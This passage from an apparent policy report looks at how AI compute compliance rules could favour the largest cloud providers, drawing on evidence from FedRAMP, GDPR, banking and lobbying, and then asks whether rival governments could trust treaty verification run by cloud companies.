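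The European Commission has also considered stronger rules for the two largest clouds under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts special duties on companies it calls gatekeepers. The Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced two investigations into whether AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers even though they fell short of the law's numerical thresholds, and a third into whether the DMA suits cloud services. *Digital Markets Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, says the third investigation covers compatibility between clouds, access to data, bundling and unbalanced contracts.

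In June 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act because they are an important gateway between businesses and their customers (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted the decisions and planned to issue them in November. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced them. Once designated, each company would have six months to comply with the Act.

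The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research group, opposes the plan. ICLE (2026) argues that Britain studied the same companies in more depth and settled for voluntary commitments, that the Data Act already deals with switching, and that the Commission is still working out whether the DMA's duties fit cloud services. The last point is a good one, since designation may achieve little if the duties were written for app stores and search engines. The British comparison is weaker, because the CMA's own investigators had recommended considering formal powers, and the CMA was still asking for more six months after it chose the voluntary route.

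### Microsoft's free security upgrades

The best-documented example of security requirements making a customer dependent on one supplier comes from the US government. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported it in November 2024 after interviewing former Microsoft employees who had worked on the company's offer to the government.

After the SolarWinds attack, President Biden ordered federal agencies in May 2021 to improve their security with measures such as stronger login checks and better logging. That August, he met technology executives at the White House and asked for help. Microsoft's Satya Nadella pledged $150 million in technical services.

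According to ProPublica, Microsoft turned this pledge into an offer to upgrade agencies' existing software licences. Many agencies had a G3 licence, which covered programs such as Word and Outlook. The more expensive G5 added Microsoft's advanced security tools. Agencies could have the upgrade free for up to a year, and Microsoft would send consultants to install it. After that, they would have to pay for G5 or remove the tools.

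Former sales staff told ProPublica that the company expected agencies to pay after the trial, because by then they would have connected the tools to their systems and trained their people on them. Replacing the tools would mean repeating that work while trying to meet the government's security requirements. The former staff compared the trial to a drug dealer's free samples. They said the company also wanted to displace rival security companies and to win cloud business from Amazon, since some of the tools incurred Azure charges.

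Many agencies, including parts of the Defense Department, accepted and later bought the more expensive licences. US law limits the free services that agencies can accept and generally requires them to let suppliers compete for contracts. Some legal experts told ProPublica that the arrangement might have broken these rules.

Microsoft replied that its only goal had been to meet an urgent request from the administration while foreign hackers were attacking federal agencies. It said agencies did not have to buy the licences afterwards and could use other suppliers. It also said its prices were transparent and that it had worked with the administration to make sure the agreements complied with the law.

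Later that month, news organisations reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft's cloud, AI and security businesses. According to ProPublica, FTC lawyers were interested in how Microsoft bundled security and cloud products with Office. The investigation continued under the Trump administration in 2025, but does not appear to have led to charges.

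Microsoft's reply and the employees' account could both be largely true. The agencies needed better security quickly, and a company can meet that need in a way that makes customers dependent on it. The sequence also fits the switching-cost model well, with a large discount at the start and full prices once leaving had become expensive. The case can't show how many agencies would have bought G5 without the offer, because ProPublica had no similar group that never received it to compare them with.

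The agencies had security duties to meet, and Microsoft made it free and easy to meet them, though no law required the agencies to choose Microsoft. An AI rule could have the same effect if it set a short deadline and a hyperscaler offered free attestation for the first year. But this is an inference from office and security software. Nobody appears to have published a measured switching cost for AI compliance, or a documented case of a developer that stayed with a cloud because its approvals would not transfer. Few companies have had to meet such rules yet, so good data probably does not exist.

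### The providers' case

Cloud companies can reasonably reply that AI work is fairly portable. Developers use much of the same software everywhere, and an Nvidia H200 on Azure is the same chip as an H200 at a smaller GPU cloud, though work written for Amazon's Trainium chips is harder to move. Microsoft also promotes tools that let AI systems operate its cloud services and help customers work across several clouds. The CMA expects AI coding agents to somewhat reduce the engineering needed for a move. Agents could rewrite an attestation policy in an afternoon, but they can't reduce the time spent waiting for a regulator.

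Providers also point to the fees they have given up. Microsoft says it abolished transfer fees worldwide for customers who leave, and its *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) presents the British changes as a further step. This benefits companies with large archives, but the fees were probably only a small part of the problem for AI compliance.

Microsoft had already made some broader promises in its AI Access Principles, which Brad Smith announced in February 2024. It said developers could sell their models through Azure's marketplace or directly to customers, and that customers who switched cloud providers could export and transfer their data. It also promised not to use confidential information from developers who build models on Azure to compete with them. This promise partly addresses the conflict of interest in having a rival run the checks. But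 Microsoft can change these principles, and they do not cover the transfer of audit evidence or approvals.

The strongest argument for compliance tools tied to a cloud is that they save customers money. An AI company that runs on a certified cloud doesn't have to prove that the data centre has locks, cameras and backup power. Under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, an application can rely on its provider's existing assessment. If this cut the cost of a certification from $2 million to $800,000, the customer would save $1.2 million, so the arrangement wouldn't be entirely harmful even though some of the work doesn't transfer to another provider.

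The cost of switching depends on whether the new provider is certified. If the customer moves from Azure to another cloud with the same certificate, it can rely on the new provider's assessment and will mainly have to update its paperwork. If it moves to a smaller GPU cloud without the certificate, it may have to pay the full $2 million, assuming that provider can meet the standard at all.

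## How compliance can favour the largest providers

A compliance rule can cost small providers more than large ones for each hour of computing they sell. For example, a smaller GPU cloud that has to pay $2 million for a certificate is at a disadvantage even if customers can leave the hyperscalers for free. The largest providers may also have more influence over what the rule requires, and a provider that checks its customers learns about the ones it competes with.

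### A cost that shrinks with size

Suppose every provider has to spend $20 million a year on identity checks, attestation, records and audits. A hyperscaler that sells 5 billion chip-hours a year, the output of about 570,000 chips running non-stop, spends $0.004 per chip-hour on compliance. A GPU cloud that sells 50 million chip-hours, from about 5,700 chips, spends $0.40.

Many providers offered H100s for $2 to $4 an hour in 2025, depending heavily on contract length. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical newer chip that rents for $8 an hour.

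| Rental price per chip-hour | Programme's share of the price, 5 billion hours | Programme's share of the price, 50 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.2% | 20% |
| $4 | 0.1% | 10% |
| $8 | 0.05% | 5% |

At $4 an hour, the programme would push a GPU cloud with a profit margin below 10 percent into a loss, but it would barely affect a hyperscaler. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on property and equipment in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), or $20 million about every 48 minutes.

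Known compliance costs are mostly much lower than $20 million. The Commerce Department's high estimate for its customer identification rule averaged $93,000 per company, or about a fifth of a cent per chip-hour for this GPU cloud. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, includes eight cloud companies' estimates of what it cost to get a service approved under FedRAMP. These ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million, or 0.6 to 7.4 cents per chip-hour when spread over 50 million chip-hours.

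The GAO figures are rough, because four of the companies left out the cost of labour and contractors. One small business that included both, along with changes to its infrastructure, reported costs of $3 million. Still, identity checks alone probably wouldn't ruin a company with 5,700 chips, though a licence that forced it to rebuild its data centre might.

### Gaining from a rule you also have to follow

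A large company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman compare this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out competitors and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs can pay off immediately, even if the rivals stay in business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals but costs the dominant company almost nothing.

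Their model has one dominant company, which sets the price, and many small rivals, which sell as much as is worthwhile at that price. The dominant company gains from a rule if:

k ÷ (1 + D ÷ ((1 − s) × F)) > c

Here *k* is the increase in the small rivals' cost of supplying one more unit, *c* is the increase in the dominant company's average cost, and *s* is its market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers cut their purchases by *D* percent and the rivals increase their supply by *F* percent. The left side is how much the price would rise if the dominant company kept its sales constant.

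Suppose a rule adds 10 cents per chip-hour to the small rivals' costs and 2 cents to the dominant company's. The dominant company has 60 percent of the market, *F* is 2 and *D* is 1. The price rises by 4.4 cents, so the company makes an extra 2.4 cents per chip-hour. If customers can easily move to foreign clouds that the rule doesn't cover, *D* might be 5. The price then rises by only 1.4 cents, which is less than the company's added cost, so it loses money on the rule. Amazon's warning to Commerce that customers would move abroad suggests it expected the second outcome.

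The three hyperscalers have about 60 percent of the cloud market between them, but they compete with one another, so each would probably gain less than the model implies.

Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the earlier theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost, by contrast, doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives a GPU cloud no immediate reason to raise its price. It does reduce profits, which may eventually lead some providers to close and others not to enter the market. The $20 million programme would therefore help hyperscalers mainly if it drove out competitors or kept them small, which could take years.

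Salop and Scheffman suggest asking whether the dominant company profits, whether its rivals suffer and whether customers are worse off. A rule can have all three effects even if no company lobbied for it. A rule can also raise prices but leave customers better off if it makes the service more valuable to them. A bank might happily pay 4 cents more for a cloud it can trust with a confidential model.

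### What a privacy law did to small suppliers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable from 25 May 2018, is a useful precedent. The law made it riskier for websites to share personal data with the outside suppliers they use for advertising, video hosting and visitor statistics. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the suppliers of more than 27,000 leading websites. They visited the sites throughout 2018 as if from France and used software to record which outside companies the browser contacted.

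One week after the deadline, the sites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15 percent and the supplier market was 17 percent more concentrated. Sites were more likely to keep the top suppliers, and Google and Facebook gained share. In a 2022 working paper, Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer large suppliers because they offer a better product or reduce legal risk. If so, a small supplier could pay for the same compliance as Google and still lose business, because its customers want a supplier that regulators will recognise.

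By the end of 2018, overall supplier use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels. In advertising, which regulators examined most closely, concentration had risen by 25.3 percent and was still 6.3 percent higher at the end of the year. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020, so some websites may have become less careful about complying once they saw little enforcement. The short-run results are more reliable than the later ones because supplier use was already growing before the law and the researchers had no clean comparison group. The study also had no price data, so it can't show that large suppliers used their position to charge more.

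Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found higher concentration (*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*).

AI developers could react to regulation much as websites did to the GDPR. A developer that is responsible for its model's security under the EU's AI Act has a good reason to choose a cloud that regulators already know. But moving an AI business takes months, while a website can drop a supplier by deleting a few lines of code. Any shift towards hyperscalers would therefore probably be slower than the one after the GDPR, and slower to reverse. This makes the 17 percent figure a poor forecast for AI computing, though a shift in the same direction is plausible.

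### Waiting for approval

The US government requires its agencies to use cloud services that FedRAMP has approved. FedRAMP had approved 300 services by April 2023, about 12 years after it began. A company usually needed a government agency to sponsor its application, and GAO found that some companies struggled to get a sponsor.

FedRAMP (2025) says it was "in crisis" in late 2024. Final approval took more than a year and sometimes almost two, and nearly 90 services were waiting. A newcomer that managed to find a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years.

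Waiting for approval can cost a small provider more than the paperwork. If the GPU cloud in the example lacks approval for a year and can't sell a tenth of its hours as a result, it loses $20 million in sales at $4 an hour. That is more than five times the highest cost any company reported to GAO. A hyperscaler with an existing approval could serve those customers in the meantime.

FedRAMP then improved quickly. It moved almost all its staff to the backlog, left agencies to judge more of the risk themselves, and began testing a route called 20x that relies on automated checks. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports 49 approvals for the 2024 fiscal year. In 2025 there were 131 through the older route and 13 through 20x. The government estimated that approval now took about five weeks.

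In November 2026, FedRAMP listed 557 certified services, including 37 under its 20x process. Many of the latest additions came from little-known software companies. Much of the old barrier therefore seems to have come from how the government ran the process. An AI regulator could avoid some of the harm by setting deadlines and hiring enough reviewers before its rule takes effect.

The record of FedRAMP approvals is less encouraging for companies that rent out chips than for software companies. GAO found that about 65 percent of the approvals agencies relied on in 2023 covered only finished software, while 4 percent covered only basic infrastructure. A small software company can run its product on a hyperscaler's approved cloud, so the number of approvals can grow without giving the hyperscaler any new competitors. FedRAMP also planned to test its 20x approval process on hyperscale infrastructure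 last.

A company without FedRAMP approval can still sell to everyone except the US government. A data centre licence like the one Microsoft proposed would be harsher, because a provider without it would lose all the business the rule covered.

### Small banks and identity checks

Banking is a closer precedent for know-your-customer rules. In 2020, GAO published a study of what 11 US banks spent on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, which includes identity checks. The cost was about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. This gap is far smaller than the hundredfold one in the chip-hour example, partly because a bank with more customers has more people to check, as a cloud provider would. The sample was too small to support firm conclusions about banks in general.

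Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a larger effect from the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which were meant to make banks safer. The economist Sam Peltzman argues that the reforms' heavy financial and administrative burden led many smaller banks to leave the business. This is weaker evidence about identity checks, because Dodd-Frank covered much more than identity checks and small American banks had been disappearing through mergers for decades.

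### Influence over the standard

Large companies can also try to shape a rule before it takes effect. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler argues that industries seek regulation for their own benefit and explains when they are likely to get it. As evidence that industries use regulation to control entry, he cites American road haulage and passenger transport, where the number of licensed operators fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959 while freight traffic grew enormously.

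An industry that wants favourable regulation needs votes or money to offer politicians, and it does best when the people who would pay for the policy are too scattered to resist. Stigler thought concentrated industries could probably invest more in campaigns for such regulation. The hyperscalers are concentrated and rich, but the companies that would pay for a bad cloud rule include Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their own lobbyists.

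Small companies can also benefit from politics. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest 3.8 percent. Stigler thought this pattern was typical of industries with many companies. According to an essay in ProMarket, he overclaims when he treats capture as the general rule. His refinery example is also a good reason to be careful about predicting which companies will benefit.

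Stigler also shows how a rule's details can reveal a competitor's influence. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railway. Road damage can't explain the difference. A similar test for an AI rule is whether it treats providers differently for reasons unrelated to safety. An exemption based on where a company is headquartered deserves this scrutiny, although a hyperscaler may benefit from it without asking for it.

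Their expertise makes it easier for large companies to influence the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who know they lack technical knowledge turn for advice to dominant companies, which have a stake in the outcome. Employees of Microsoft, Intel and Huawei helped write RFC 9334, the internet standard for attestation. They had the relevant knowledge, and the standard doesn't require anyone to buy their products. But if a government made a particular evidence format compulsory, a company whose systems already produced it would have almost nothing to change, while its competitors might need a year of engineering work.

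Research on AI companies' influence only partly supports the idea that they want rules that keep out competitors. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academic research and nine information management. The experts mainly worried that regulatory capture would leave AI with weak rules, no rules, or rules with the wrong priorities. The interviews show what experts fear, but they don't measure how often companies succeed in influencing policy.

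*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, compares AI companies with older industries such as tobacco and oil. The study used news articles about large AI events and found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Such a study can show which methods companies use, but articles about summits are less likely to cover the technical meetings where a cloud standard takes shape.

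Public comments alone seem to be a weak channel for company influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses supplied less evidence than those from other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence in their comments. The study can't rule out influence through private meetings, and it measured the evidence commenters supplied, not its effect on the final rules.

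Lobbying reports show how much companies spend on some of those private contacts. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, gives figures for federal lobbying in the first half of 2026:

| Company | Spending | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to previous years |
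| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft or any other Big Tech company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). In Brussels, Google and Amazon each have more meetings with EU officials than any single European company, according to another Financial Times analysis (Kitson 2026, *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*).

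These totals cover every subject the companies lobby on, so they are a poor guide to what each company asked for. They also include money spent on opposite sides of the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed and Microsoft supported. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the technology industry has seldom lobbied for new barriers against competitors in recent decades, although large companies have often used existing regulations to their advantage. The hyperscalers' objections to Commerce's identity rule largely fit this description. Microsoft's 2023 licensing proposal is an exception, at least in its likely effect.

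### What a provider learns from its checks

A provider that enforces a compliance rule also collects information about its customers. In 2024, for example, the US Commerce Department proposed reports on AI training that would have covered a foreign customer's training schedule, chips, owners and security.

A hyperscaler that sells its own models could use such details in several ways. Suppose it learns that a rival is training on 20,000 of its chips and will finish in March. It could move its own launch up to February, or refuse a discount on extra chips, knowing the rival can't switch providers in the middle of the run. If it also holds shares in another developer, it could use the information to decide how much more to invest.

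Providers already know much of this from contracts and bills, so a compliance rule would mostly add the purpose of the work, the owners' identity and the security history. This extra information may still be valuable. For example, a provider may know from its bills that a customer rented 20,000 chips, but learn only from a report that the customer used them to train one very large model.

The nearest documented precedent is Amazon's online marketplace, where independent sellers compete with Amazon's own retail business. In 2020, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon used non-public data about these sellers to help make its retail decisions. Amazon disagreed, but in 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments not to use the data in that way. The case concerned retail goods, so it is not evidence that AWS has misused information about AI developers. It does show that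 regulators take the risk seriously when one company runs a market and also sells in it.

A rule could require providers to keep compliance staff separate from the teams that build models and choose investments. It could also forbid providers from using compliance data for any other purpose, and require them to log who opens each file. These safeguards would discourage casual misuse. Violations would be harder to prove, because a provider that used the data to move a launch from March to February would appear to be competing normally.

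The same risk could work against hyperscalers. Most smaller GPU clouds don't sell frontier models, so a developer that has to reveal its plans to its cloud provider might prefer one of them. This advantage would disappear if the rule required the GPU cloud to pass the reports to a hyperscaler, as Commerce proposed for foreign companies that resell American cloud services.

### When the cost to competition may be worth it

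Large providers may deserve some of the business they would gain. They can afford specialists in hardware attacks, round-the-clock monitoring and guards at every site. The breaches at Phala and NEAR AI in November 2026 show that small companies selling unusually private AI services can make serious mistakes. If a rule moves sensitive work to safer data centres, the resulting concentration is partly a sign that the rule is working. But a security failure at a hyperscaler can expose far more customers at once, and a provider's reputation is weak evidence that any particular data centre is secure.

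Small companies can also buy compliance that they couldn't afford to build. If a specialist developed the $20 million programme and sold it to 20 GPU clouds, each with 50 million chip-hours, each cloud would pay $1 million plus the specialist's profit. Its cost would fall from 40 cents per chip-hour to a little over 2 cents. The GDPR created this kind of demand. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of privacy-related suppliers more than doubled in 2018. Software and legal advice are easy to share, but each GPU cloud would still need its own locks and guards. If the specialist were a hyperscaler, its customers would also depend on a competitor for permission to operate.

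Thresholds could exempt small providers altogether, but a GPU cloud just below the threshold would have a strong reason not to grow. People who want to avoid the checks would also go to exempt providers, which is why Commerce decided against exempting small companies from its identity rule. A threshold based on the size of the customer's job, as in Egan and Heim's scheme, largely avoids both problems, because a small provider would have to run the checks only for very large jobs.

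Governments could also change who pays. Suppose one hyperscaler sells 5 billion chip-hours and ten GPU clouds sell 50 million each. If each provider runs its own compliance programme for $20 million, the total is $220 million. If the government instead ran the checks for the same total and charged by usage, every provider would pay 4 cents per chip-hour. The hyperscaler would probably object, because its bill would rise from $20 million to $200 million, but small providers would no longer pay more per chip-hour than large ones.

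Even a rule that harms competition can be worth having. Peltzman points out that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far better than small ones, yet the requirement may still improve health on balance. An AI rule that raised prices by 4.4 cents per chip-hour on 8 billion chip-hours a year would cost customers about $350 million annually. It would justify that cost if it reduced the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by about 1 in 2,900. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, but if shared tools or an hourly charge gave the same protection for half the cost, it would be hard to defend making customers pay the other $175 million.

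## Whether rival governments could accept checks run by a cloud company

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the training of very large AI models. Each would want evidence that the other was keeping its promise, but Chinese officials would have much less reason than American ones to trust a compliance report from an American cloud company. If Amazon falsified a report, American regulators could fine it, search its offices or take away its licence, while the Chinese government could do none of these things.

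A treaty would also change the cloud company's position. The company helps its own government check compliance with a national law, but under a treaty, foreign governments check whether that government itself has complied, and the company is on the side being checked.

### The argument against

The case against relying on a cloud company has four premises:

1. A verifier must be independent of the party it inspects.
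2. A cloud company has to obey its home government.
3. It controls the machines that produce the evidence.
4. It profits from the result.

If all four are true, a rival government has little reason to believe the company. Probability makes this more precise. Suppose the rival thinks there is a chance *p* that the other country is cheating, and that a cheating country would still get a clean report with probability *q*. A country that complies always gets one. After reading a clean report, the rival should put the chance of cheating at:

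p × q ÷ (p × q + 1 − p)

Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a country is cheating, and then the cloud company reports no violations. Assume that a compliant country always gets a clean report. If a cheating country would also get one 95 percent of the time, the rival should still put the chance of cheating at 19 percent, so it has learned almost nothing from the report. If a cheating country would get one only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls to 2.4 percent. The company might be completely honest in both cases, but its report is useful to the rival only if it would probably have been different had the country cheated.

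A verifier does not have to be independent of both governments, as long as it does not share the inspected party's interest in hiding a violation. In bilateral nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, though neither was neutral. An American cloud company could therefore give Washington believable evidence about a Chinese developer that rented its chips, although US export rules have made such rentals harder. The company's evidence would be harder for Beijing to trust when it concerned American compliance, because the company may share its own country's interest in hiding a violation.

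The hardest objection to answer is that a cloud company would obey its home government. The American laws that worry foreign customers mostly require companies to hand over data or stop serving someone. An order to lie to foreign inspectors would be much rarer, and a company might fight it in court. But if the US government had decided to break a treaty, it could quietly ask a few employees for help, and China would have no good way of finding out.

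Control of the machines matters because people with physical access can extract attestation keys. Foreign inspectors could reduce this risk by sealing the racks, installing cameras and making surprise visits. The inspectors would then do much of the verification, and the cloud company would mostly host them. Relying on the chip maker's signature instead wouldn't help China much, because Nvidia, Intel and AMD are also American.

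The profit motive is the weakest reason for a rival government to distrust a cloud company's checks. China would not believe a US government laboratory any more than Amazon, even if the laboratory had nothing to gain financially. Profit matters more when a company might cheat without its government's knowledge, for example to protect a developer that it partly owns. Fines could reduce that risk, as could keeping cloud companies and developers under separate ownership.

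Allies can relax some of these premises. They suspect each other less, so *p* starts lower. If it starts at 2 percent, a clean report lowers it to 1 percent, even if the check misses half of all violations. Allies can also agree on legal limits to what a company's home government may demand of it, and go to court if that government breaks them. Microsoft's supervision of G42 in the United Arab Emirates required less trust than checks between allies would, because Microsoft was helping to reassure its own government about a foreign company.

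### How the problem arose between allies

European governments have had to decide how far to trust American cloud companies with their data. Propp (2026) reports in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than 70 percent of the European cloud market, while EU providers have about 15 percent. The European Commission worries that the US government could use these companies to obtain European data or cut off European customers.

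The first worry is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American law enforcement demand data from a company under US jurisdiction even if the data is stored in Europe. The EU and the US have negotiated on and off since 2019 over a joint procedure for such requests, but the talks have stalled under the second Trump administration. The Dutch government recently cited the CLOUD Act when it blocked an American company from buying the operator of the Dutch national ID system.

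In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. His answer is good evidence that a cloud company would obey its home government, since a company has a strong commercial reason to give such a guarantee if it can. But it concerns the disclosure of genuine data and does not show that Microsoft would falsify evidence.

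The worry about being cut off grew after February 2025, when the Trump administration imposed sanctions on senior officials of the International Criminal Court. According to Propp, the officials lost access to Visa and Mastercard payments and to online marketplaces including Amazon's. A treaty check could face a similar risk if an American company ran the verification service, because Washington could order the company to stop serving the other side during a dispute, when both sides would most need the evidence.

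Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can also compel companies to produce evidence held abroad. OVH, the French cloud company, has said that it complies with the CLOUD Act and similar foreign laws, and Canadian prosecutors have ordered it to supply data. European ownership would therefore reduce the influence of American law on a provider, but would not make it immune to foreign orders.

### The EU's fight over sovereignty requirements

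The dispute reached the EU's technical standards first. France wanted the highest level of a planned EU security certificate for cloud services to require immunity from foreign law. Countries with a stronger free-market tradition, such as the Netherlands, resisted, and a 2024 draft dropped the requirement. The EU still had not established the certificate by June 2026. Propp writes that by then, most of the northern countries that had been sceptical of France's wider campaign for European technology had come to support it.

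On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would set four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy. An annex to the Act contains the criteria. Propp reports the Commission's estimates of how many public contracts would need each level.

| Level | Main requirements | Share of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider, its equipment and the data are in the EU. No foreign law makes the provider report software flaws to a foreign government before anyone is known to have exploited them. | About 70% |
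| 2 | As level 1, plus measures that prevent foreign access to data, foreign disruption of the service and the enforcement of foreign sanctions | About 20% |
| 3 | As level 2, but the provider must be free of foreign control and its staff must be EU citizens | Under 10% |
| 4 | As level 3, plus components free of foreign control and the highest security certificate | About 1% |

The law firm Pinsent Masons thinks the hyperscalers' existing services are likely to meet levels 1 and 2, but that may be optimistic. Propp points out that even level 1 could conflict with American rules on reporting software flaws. At level 2, Microsoft could encrypt a customer's data so that its own staff can't read it. It would also have to show that it would not enforce American sanctions that lack a basis in European law, and encryption can't show that.

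Two exceptions could let American companies back in. A public body could use a provider that falls short of the requirements if no adequate alternative exists. France gave this reason in 2023 for keeping its national store of health data with Microsoft, though it has since decided to move to a French provider. The Commission could also open level 3 to companies from countries whose laws meet certain conditions. The US would have trouble meeting the condition that a country not force providers to disrupt services, including through sanctions.

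The annex covers software but explicitly excludes hardware, a gap that matters more for AI verification than for office software. A European cloud could apparently qualify for the most sensitive work while running Nvidia chips, whose attestation keys trace back to an American company. A French ministry may consider this a reasonable compromise because Europe makes no comparable chips, but a rival that suspected the US government of tampering with the hardware would not.

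The companies' objections have mostly concerned trade. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) sets out the opposition of CCIA, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google. ICLE argues that complete insulation isn't realistically available for the most important cloud and AI services, and that pressure to use the higher levels may spread to private customers. ICLE has a point about availability, but most of the contracts are at the lower levels, where the Act would not require complete insulation.

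Some supporters of European technology think the Act is too weak. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, concludes that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European alternative grow. The Commission's figures give this some support. OVH has estimated that European providers need 15 percent of public cloud purchasing reserved for them to reach a competitive size, but levels 3 and 4 together cover at most about 11 percent of contracts.

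The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act was still a proposal when the European Parliamentary Research Service last updated its briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), on 18 November 2026. The briefing reports support from several EU organisations and complaints of discrimination, mostly from outside the EU. The sovereignty levels are likely to be one of the main points of conflict between the Parliament and national governments, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament were calling in November for the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies.

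Events have helped their case. William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* notes that a leading American AI model was suspended nine days after the Commission's proposal. The timing matches the US government's action against Anthropic that June. A European data centre would not have protected Anthropic's customers.

### What a sovereign cloud changes

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have responded with "sovereign cloud" products, which give customers more control over where their data is and who can reach it.

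| Company | Product | What stays American |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A European Sovereign Cloud, opened in Germany in January 2026, with its own European companies and EU-based staff | The ultimate owner and the software |
| Microsoft | An EU boundary for storing and processing data, and a version that customers can run without an internet connection | Microsoft itself, or just the software if the customer runs it |
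| Google | Among other options, a French service run by S3NS, a company that the defence group Thales controls | The software and its updates |

The technical changes do provide real protection. If only European staff have access, an engineer in Seattle can't quietly copy a file. Microsoft's *Navigating digital sovereignty at the frontier of transformation* (2026) describes an expansion, announced in February, of the company's disconnected service for customers who want critical systems to keep working when cut off from the outside. An American order to switch off a service would have no immediate effect on a machine that Microsoft can't reach. But the customer would eventually need security updates, which the US could stop Microsoft from supplying.

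The legal changes are smaller. A European subsidiary has to follow European law, but its American parent still owns it, and the CLOUD Act covers data that the parent controls. Courts might have to decide whether the parent controls the data of a carefully separated subsidiary. Google's arrangement goes further because Thales controls the operating company. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European cloud. That commitment is valuable, but Microsoft could lose, and customers may need the service before the court rules.

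These products also protect a customer's secrets from the provider and its home government, while a treaty verifier would want to learn something about what the customer is doing. If a European government ran AI on a disconnected Microsoft system in its own building, Microsoft would know little about what the machines were doing, so it could not honestly vouch for them. The same protections could make a sovereign cloud a good place to hide a prohibited training run.

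### Chinese clouds and the same doubts in reverse

An American official would have at least as much reason to doubt a report from Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Propp notes that China also has rules on reporting software flaws to the government, so Chinese companies might not qualify even for the EU's lowest assurance level.

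The US already relies on Chinese buyers of H200 chips to report who uses them remotely, but it limits the chips' speed and number, which reduces the damage from a false report. Under a treaty, a false report could hide a training run on chips that the US had never sold or counted.

Exchanging reports would not solve the problem, because each government knows it could influence its own companies and would reasonably assume that the other could do the same.

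### What treaty researchers propose

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to detect violations even by states determined to hide them. The paper draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. The system covers work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Cloud companies would be among those inspected. They and the AI developers would have to declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for, and a verifier would check these declarations.

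The verifier would have to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large clusters remained hidden. A cheating state would exploit the weakest of these checks, so excellent evidence about declared training runs is of little use if the state can build a secret data centre. A cloud company's records could help verify the declared work, but they contain almost no information about machines the company does not run.

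Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, or "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four points:
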